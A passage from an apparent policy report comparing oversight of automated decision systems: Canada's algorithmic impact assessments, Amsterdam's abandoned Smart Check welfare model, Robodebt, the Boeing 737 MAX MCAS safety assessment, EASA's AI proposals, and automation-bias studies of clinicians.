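At Level II and above, departments must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and other identities. The expert reviewer at Level II does not have to be very independent, because the Directive allows reviewers from another part of government, including the federal government, and contractors whom the department pays.

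The requirements increase most from Level II to Level III, where human decisions, contingency plans and senior approval all become compulsory. The contingency plans are for when the system is unavailable, and are the Directive's nearest equivalent to planning for disengagement. It isn't obvious why they are required only from Level III, since applications would also pile up if a Level II system that sorts visa applications failed. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question for every department on whether a non-automated alternative is available during a long outage, but a department can answer "no".

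The Directive doesn't prohibit any system because of its score, although the Treasury Board could refuse to approve one at Level IV. The 2023 text also doesn't specifically require departments to stop a system that is causing harm. Departments must monitor outcomes, but the Directive doesn't specify which outcomes should lead them to switch a system off, or what evidence they would need to switch it back on.

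### What departments have published

In September 2023 a member of Parliament asked for a list of every assessment since the Directive began, along with any cases of non-compliance. The reply from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM* (2023), lists seven published assessments, which the department said was more than any other department or agency had. The department also reported no findings of non-compliance and a perfect score on the relevant questions in a federal review of departmental management.

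All seven systems were at Level II. They included tools for visitor visas, spousal applications and privately sponsored refugees, and three of the seven didn't use AI. Level II is the highest level at which a department needs neither a human final decision nor senior approval, so the shared rating raises some suspicion that the department was avoiding those requirements. The systems could also have the same rating because they do similar work with similar data and Level II covers a quarter of the scale. The department goes beyond what Level II requires for at least one of them. When it expanded its visa-sorting system, it announced in *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022) that officers would make every final decision and that only an officer could refuse an application.

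The reply doesn't state how many systems needed an assessment, so the seven assessments can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The same reply covers the Immigration and Refugee Board, a separate tribunal, which had done no assessments and had bought no automated decision-making services. It doesn't state whether the tribunal had built any systems itself. The immigration department's *Uses of technology across the department* is more useful for checking compliance, because it lists the department's tools with a column for each one's assessment. Outsiders can look for gaps in that column, but they can't tell from the list whether any tools were left out.

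Some assessments have appeared late in a system's life. The department began testing its visa-sorting system on applications from China in 2018, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. It published the algorithmic impact assessment on 21 January 2022 and announced three days later that the system would handle all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The late publication wasn't necessarily a breach, since the pilot predated the 2020 compliance date. But three days gave people outside the department very little time to read the assessment, find a problem and persuade officials to act on it. Earlier publication is possible. The pay assistant's assessment came out in April 2024, while the tool was still a prototype running on synthetic data, according to its record on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

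The Secretariat consulted more than 30 stakeholder groups in 2022 for its third review of the Directive. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, lists peer review, contingency planning and the timing of publication among the challenges. The amendments that followed in April 2023 widened the Directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review.

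The latest revision, of 24 June 2025, was meant to improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. Departments must now formally approve updates to their assessments as well as make them. The questionnaire grew from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to the current 65 and 41. Under the 2025 wording, departments consider whether any of their data could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, and whether criminals might try to exploit the system. They also rate the effects a decision "could have", rather than those it "will likely" have, as in the older version. This matters for systems like the benefit model, which is likely to have no effect on any one claimant but could cost someone money if a prediction is wrong. A new question covers that case directly by having departments rate how serious it would be if the system wrongly overlooked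 someone.

### Self-scoring and publication

One objection to the Canadian system is that departments score their own systems and have reasons to want a low score, since a lower level means fewer reviews and approvals. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the questionnaire, displays the score and invites departments to use it as many times as they need. This helps with planning, but it also lets a team find out which answers would keep its score below a threshold. The instructions add to the problem by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it also means that a team can lower its score on risk questions by not finding out the answers.

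Departments also earn more credit for having a procedure than for its results. In the benefit model's assessment, the department earned 2 mitigation points for letting officers override the model and 1 for logging the overrides. No question in that version covered how often officers override the model or how many errors the spot checks find, so the department would have earned the same 3 points even if its officers never overrode the model.

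The department seems not to have expected anyone to read parts of the assessment closely. It used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's rights and why it would have little effect on their dignity and privacy. It also reported that the model connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but then claimed a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system. The contradiction didn't affect the impact level, but a reviewer should have caught it.

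Defenders of the system can reply that anyone can find these problems because the department had to publish its answers. A journalist or an applicant's lawyer can read each answer in a Canadian assessment, recalculate the score and compare it with another department's. This is an advantage over the EU's arrangement for CV-scoring tools, where the provider assesses itself and outsiders may never see the reasoning.

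However, outsiders can mostly check whether the answers are consistent, but it is harder to check whether they are true. The benefit department stated that it had a documented process for testing its data for bias, but that the documentation was not public. It reported that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, or that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" really need none. A reader can't tell from the assessment which meaning is correct. If it is the second, one in ten of the claims labelled "no change" would be mislabelled, and some of the people affected would be owed money.

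Peer review could settle questions like this, but it starts only at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have caught the error. The Treasury Board could fix this with fairly little work by having someone outside the department check any score within a few points of a threshold. For the benefit model, that person would have needed to check only 30 points, and could have started with whether unemployed people are vulnerable.

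## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: assessed, piloted and abandoned

Amsterdam spent about four years on Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city assessed it more thoroughly than most governments would, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

Outsiders know a lot about Amsterdam's model because the city immediately answered a records request from journalists, and later ran their tests on data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the project's history, as reported by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and a Dutch newspaper.

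Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city's stated aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

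### What the model predicted

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city. The city planned for Smart Check to eventually replace the caseworker's initial screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share finding a real problem.

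The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those scoring above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". That label covers more than fraud, because an honest applicant who misreads a form can also deserve a second look. The score was based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and obvious stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic added to a score.

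The model was trained on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided which of those cases were investigation-worthy, and the city admitted that this was partly subjective, so the model learned to predict investigators' opinions, including any prejudices. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many people when used on the wider population.

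### Approvals and one refusal

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and a quick security scan. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The city would probably have received credit for each of these steps on a scored questionnaire like Canada's.

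In late 2021, the Smart Check team first presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and it thought the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. The council also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its figures, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

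The team removed age and some other variables, then continued. This addressed part of the first objection but almost none of the others. For example, a fairer model doesn't answer the objection that 3% is too little fraud to justify profiling every applicant. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

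### Measuring fairness

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test produced bad results in May 2022.

To compare groups, the city used the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in that group. It equals the share of the group that the model flags multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. Lighthouse Reports gives both figures for the first model:

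- Dutch applicants: 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.7%
- non-Dutch applicants: 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.7%

The model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged (177/137 ≈ 1.29).

The same figures also support the opposite complaint, that the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 40% were flagged wrongly, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The city considered this measure, the false discovery rate, but rejected it because it describes the model's efficiency rather than the burden on each group. That seems reasonable, since someone under investigation is unlikely to care how many of the other flags were right.

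A third measure, the false positive rate, counts only people whose applications were in order. The model wrongly flagged 43.88% of these people among non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% among Dutch applicants, so the non-Dutch rate was 70% higher. On the city's measure, it was 29% higher. The gap is smaller on that measure because it divides by all applicants, including those whose applications needed checking. In these data, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed checking, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be flagged by mistake. The false positive rate is probably more relevant to an applicant who filled in the form correctly.

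The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases that were in order. This weakened any link the model had learned between foreign nationality and suspicion, even though nationality was not an input. Western and non-Western applicants then had nearly equal false positive shares.

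However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. When groups need checking at different rates, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure, so the city had to choose which inequality to keep. The reweighting also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city hadn't tested for parenthood, and the journalists found the problem later.

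Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that reweighting by migration background could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular postcodes, and that nobody would easily notice.

### The pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, a Dutch law article on protection against risk profiling, takes its figures from the city's final evaluation. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Applicants could opt out, and nobody did. (People who are asking a city for money may not want to begin by refusing its checks.)

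When Smart Check flagged an application, a staff member had to work through a checklist of six questions before it could go to an enforcement specialist. One question was whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. A different employee made the final decision on the benefit. Staff also had training and written instructions intended to prevent automation bias, though experiments on human reviewers are a better guide to whether such precautions work. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, concludes that the staff's discretion probably kept Smart Check outside the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling.

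The table shows which applicants were more likely to face a wrongful flag at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Roughly equal | The city made no correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

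Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed from the manual process. The city concluded in its own evaluation that the model selected applications more effectively than caseworkers, with fewer false positives. The city and the journalists might be judging the same small improvement differently.

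The sources also differ on the pilot's design, which makes this hard to settle. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the manual process, so the city had nothing to compare it with during those months. If so, that was a serious flaw in a pilot meant to show whether the model was better than people.

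In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although the first figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work.

### Why the bias came back

The model failed partly because it flagged too many applicants. More than half of the cases it was trained on needed investigation, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

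The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to have found the cause. One likely contributor is that reweighting adjusts a model to a particular set of past cases. The city chose weights that balanced the errors in its old data. If the people who applied in the summer of 2023 included a different share of foreign applicants, or if those applicants had different kinds of assets and housing, the same weights could overcorrect. The correction also dealt only with nationality, so it did not maintain the balance between men and women.

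Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong, in line with the city's usual experience, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A fair coin tossed 204 times would give a split at least that uneven almost one time in five. The pilot was therefore too small to show convincingly whether the model was biased against women.

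This makes the alderman's reason for stopping rather odd. The city's condition was that it could rule out unwanted discrimination "with certainty", which, as Çapkurt points out, nobody can ever do. She thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the unwanted kinds. The EU AI Act requires testing against thresholds that the provider sets in advance, which would have forced the city to decide before the pilot how much bias was acceptable. With a limit of, say, a 10% difference between groups, it could also have worked out beforehand that 1,582 applications were far too few to test this.

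### Did the assessment work?

The city deserves credit for testing the model for bias, trying to fix the bias it found, testing again on live cases and stopping when the fix didn't last. The pilot affected some 1,600 applicants in a city with about 35,000 welfare recipients. Very few governments test a system this way, and fewer drop one after spending half a million euros on it. Disengagement was easy because the city still had caseworkers who could take the task back.

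The city stopped Smart Check because of measurements and a politician who was willing to act on them, not because of the impact assessments or expert approvals. It took the second set of measurements on people who could face a real investigation as a result, even though it had shown in 2022 that it could test the model without consequences. It could have run the model alongside caseworkers for a year without acting on its results, which would have produced a larger sample and a proper comparison.

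De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should never have got that far. De Zwart agreed that the city had used every responsible-AI tool, but said it had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues against risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration in general. Amnesty argues that governments have no reliable data on who commits fraud, so they train models on substitutes such as innocent mistakes in applications. It also argues that all the available data reflect past discrimination, and that removing individual characteristics can't correct this.

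The first argument fits Smart Check well, since its labels were investigators' opinions about errors of every kind. The second fits less neatly. Amnesty holds that these systems inevitably single out marginalised groups, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. (It also did so to women and parents, which is closer to what Amnesty would predict.)

Both arguments also count against the caseworkers, who choose whom to investigate on suspicion. The city's own analysis found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that going back to the manual process was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Anyone who rejects profiling altogether needs another way to select cases, such as checking applications at random or checking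 everyone. Amsterdam visited every applicant at home until 2007, and few people would want to return to that.

Even so, the argument that the model should have been rejected earlier is stronger than the argument that the assessment worked as it should. The council's complaint about proportionality could have been settled without a bias test, by deciding whether a problem in 3% of applications justified scoring all of them. Someone with the power to reject the model could have made that decision in March 2022, before the first test results and about a year before the pilot. The welfare clients could only advise, and the assessments focused on how to build the model well.

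### Robodebt

Australia's government had a much plainer reason to reject its Robodebt welfare scheme before launch. The scheme, which used no machine learning, spread a person's yearly income from tax office records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared to the welfare agency. If a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then truthfully declared no income for six months on benefits, averaging would attribute A$1,000 to her in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The agency would then demand benefits back unless she could prove the average was wrong.

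The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Early in 2015 officials also told the responsible minister that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary and left out the lawyers' advice. The scheme was expected to save more than a billion dollars, and no rule obliged anyone to publish the advice or resolve the issue it raised before launch. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the alderman knew that other parties would see the pilot's results, and he later said they would "rightly" have criticised him for continuing.

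Robodebt began as a pilot in mid-2015, and the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019 despite further warnings. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the agency chose not to appeal, which kept the reasoning out of open court. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft opinion, and the department that had commissioned it never asked for a final version. By the end the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

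## The Boeing 737 MAX: a risk assessment that relied on human intervention

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software involved in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, followed rules its engineers had written. Like Robodebt, it used no machine learning. The case is relevant to AI oversight because Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS moved the controls by mistake, the pilots would notice and correct it at once.

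Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both inquiries because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the US. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing expected of pilots with what the flight recorders showed.

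### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose position ("trim") determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall. It worked like this:

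1. MCAS became active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.
3. If the reading exceeded a threshold, which depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. On the accident flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
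5. If the pilots used their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and lowered the nose again.

With a working sensor, this ends by itself because lowering the nose reduces the angle. But a sensor that reads 20 degrees too high may stay above the threshold whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS never reaches the fourth step and keeps repeating the fifth. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the error, but MCAS didn't do this.

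Pilots could counter MCAS in two ways. They could override it with the trim switches on each control wheel, which stopped or reversed the stabiliser at any time, but with a faulty sensor the override lasted five seconds. They could also disengage it with the cutout switches between the two pilots, which disconnected the electric motor from all trim commands, including the pilots' own. The crew then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

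The cutout switches didn't put the aircraft in a safe state by themselves, because the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it. A crew that cut the power with the nose still trimmed down also lost the motor that could have raised it quickly. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which can be very hard to turn at high speed because of the force of the air on the stabiliser.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

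Aircraft makers sort possible failures into four classes by severity: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. By convention, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. That rating meant Boeing expected unintended activation to make the aircraft harder to control or the pilots busier, but not to cause a crash.

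The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing concluded that they would readily recognise the problem because the trim wheel would turn, the control column would get heavier or the flight path would change. Boeing also concluded that they could then return to level flight with the column or the trim. If the stabiliser kept moving, it expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow an existing procedure: hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

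This reasoning is somewhat circular. The severity class determines how much protection a design needs, so by assuming that pilots would protect the aircraft from MCAS, Boeing reduced the protection it had to build into MCAS. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could make MCAS counteract the crew.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so the forces wouldn't last "for any significant duration". Neither phrase specifies a time in seconds that testers could compare with a pilot's response.

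Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In a real aircraft the same sensor also feeds other systems, so its failure sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. None of these warnings occurred in the simulator, and Boeing's written assessment of the trim system also left them out. The test therefore didn't show how pilots would respond to MCAS while dealing with the other warnings.

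In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise how MCAS worked at low speeds. Pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating.

The FAA reviewed and accepted the assessment. The agency delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX examines conflicts of interest in that arrangement.

### Three flights with a faulty reading

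MCAS activated by mistake on three flights: the two that crashed and the one before Lion Air 610. On that earlier flight, the same aircraft had the same fault but a different crew. The table uses the NTSB's figures.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
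| Crew's first response | Electric trim | Electric trim | Electric trim, which only partly countered it |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations | Not used | Used after two activations, later reversed |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. The captain moved the switches to cutout and then back to normal, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light, all symptoms of the bad reading, but the aircraft went back into service with the fault.

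On flight 610, the crew trusted their instruments so little that they asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They countered MCAS twice and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This disabled MCAS, although nothing in the cockpit indicated this. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement with electric trim, but the last few only partly.

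The Ethiopian captain began trimming about three seconds after the first MCAS movement ended. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. He fully countered that movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, based on the recorder data. They then had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, so the power was probably back on, perhaps because the pilots wanted the motor to help them raise the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

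None of the three crews went straight to the runaway stabiliser procedure when MCAS first activated. One likely reason is that the failure didn't look like the one Boeing had described. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and started again later. Meanwhile the stick shaker was warning them about a stall, for which the usual remedy is to lower the nose. The pilots were resisting the software rather than trusting it, so this wasn't automation bias. They had authority to override it and did so more than 20 times on flight 610, without finding out what was wrong.

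### Should the crews have coped?

Boeing repeatedly asserted that pilots should have been able to handle the malfunction easily, according to Kitroeff's (2019) *New York Times* report on the NTSB's findings. Some evidence supports this. The cutout switches worked, the procedure already existed, and one crew with the same fault on the same aircraft landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also had more guidance, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

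Boeing hadn't explained MCAS in the manual that pilots used, so the Lion Air crews had to diagnose the problem without knowing the system existed. Even the crew that landed didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. They used the cutout switches only after MCAS had activated several times, and then briefly turned the power back on.

The NTSB mainly replies that a safety assessment shouldn't depend on whether a good crew could cope. It cites the general view among industry experts that designers should limit the consequences of any human error. The report dealt with the gap between how Boeing and the FAA expected crews to react and how these crews reacted. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in its announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

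Simple arithmetic supports the NTSB. If nine in ten crews coped with an MCAS failure, and the failure happened once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major hazard, there would be a crash about once in a million flight hours. That is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To justify the rating, Boeing needed almost every crew to succeed, including tired and inexperienced ones.

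The weakness in the method was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The guidance Boeing followed dated from 1988. The NTSB compared the 737 MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages didn't help the crew work out that ice had blocked their airspeed probes.

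In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require their installation.

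### Grounding the aircraft and letting it fly again

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying with the same software. The agency's emergency directive gave pilots better instructions but still relied on them to intervene. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed four months later.

Regulators acted much faster after the second crash. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. The FAA still said on 12 March that its review gave no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data on the flight. All three acted before the cause had been established, and Ethiopian investigators didn't publish their preliminary report until April.

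*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the authority to stop a system from the evidence that justifies using it. The regulators had the authority but disagreed about the evidence. China considered two crashes of a new model shortly after take-off, less than five months apart, enough to justify grounding it, while the FAA wanted data linking the crashes. China's standard seems better suited to this decision, because a mistaken grounding would have cost airlines a lot of money, while a mistaken delay could have killed another planeload of people. It also helps that a parked airliner is already in a safe state and that airlines could use other aircraft for at least some flights.

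The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. The FAA also required changes to the trim wiring, new procedures, simulator training for pilots and a test flight for each stored aircraft.

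EASA followed in January 2021 with its own condition, which explicitly allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake, so that it wouldn't keep distracting them. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023, almost four years after the grounding.

Regulators decided what had to change on the MAX, and what evidence they needed, before it could carry passengers again. The AI frameworks leave these questions open. The regulators also changed the order of the safeguards, so the software now deals with a faulty sensor itself, with the pilots as backup.

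### What European regulators propose for machine learning

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to prepare for AI-based assistance and for teams of people and AI. The comment period closed on 10 March 2026. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

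EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 0, a system gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, for example by helping a pilot analyse a situation. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. MCAS contained no AI, but it divided work with the pilots much as a Level 2 system does.

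EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on newer technical guidance for Level 3. This level covers operations in which the person responsible is somewhere else or isn't present at all. In such operations, a manufacturer couldn't assume that a pilot would rescue the aircraft, so the system would have to deal with a failed sensor and keep the aircraft flying.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) comes close to naming the mistake in the MCAS assessment. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and calls for a workable human role that covers training, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests authorities ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations", and whether the evidence covers unusual conditions. These are good questions, but Boeing could have answered yes to both in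 2016 by pointing to its simulator tests. A stricter rule would require manufacturers to simulate the underlying fault, with every alarm it sets off, and record how long ordinary crews take to respond.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as other systems. Both demands are reasonable, but they would not have prevented the MAX crashes, because the pilots had the final authority on paper and MCAS had gone through the ordinary certification process.

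EASA also plans to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions at first. Aviation standards grade components by the worst failure they could contribute to, with A for catastrophic, B for hazardous and C for major. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will initially reject machine-learning components graded A or B. EASA would also bar systems from continuing to learn in operation, so updates would go through a controlled process on the ground.

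This limit is sensible, but it depends on manufacturers grading the hazard correctly. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS corresponds to grade C, so a machine-learning version with the same rating would have been within the limit.

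## Doctors and child-welfare screeners overruling AI advice

The 737 MAX pilots had to diagnose a fault within minutes while alarms sounded. A doctor reading a scan usually works in calmer conditions, so should find it easier to catch a wrong AI output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on overseers being able to catch such errors. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI errors, Bauer (2026) argues that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, and that this is a poor proxy for the ability to override the AI. Experiments can measure that ability directly.

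### How researchers test reviewers

The usual experiment uses cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. Reviewers judge them with and without AI advice, some of which is wrong, and the researchers compare the errors. In a crossover design, each reviewer judges the same cases both ways, with a break in between to forget the first answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms in twenty brain scans with and without AI software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

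Other researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups and plant errors in one group's advice. Either way, some of the advice has to be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error without distinguishing good advice from bad.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Bauer cites a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for anterior cruciate ligament tears on knee MRI scans. Each clinician read 200 scans twice, 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and confidence rating. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias.

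In 8,000 readings, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. Of those 290, 132 came from clinicians who had been right on their own but were wrong when they saw a wrong AI diagnosis. Automation bias therefore made up a large share of a much smaller number of errors. The AI's advice also corrected clinicians' errors 833 times. Some of the 132 errors were probably ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same scan two weeks apart don't always reach the same diagnosis.

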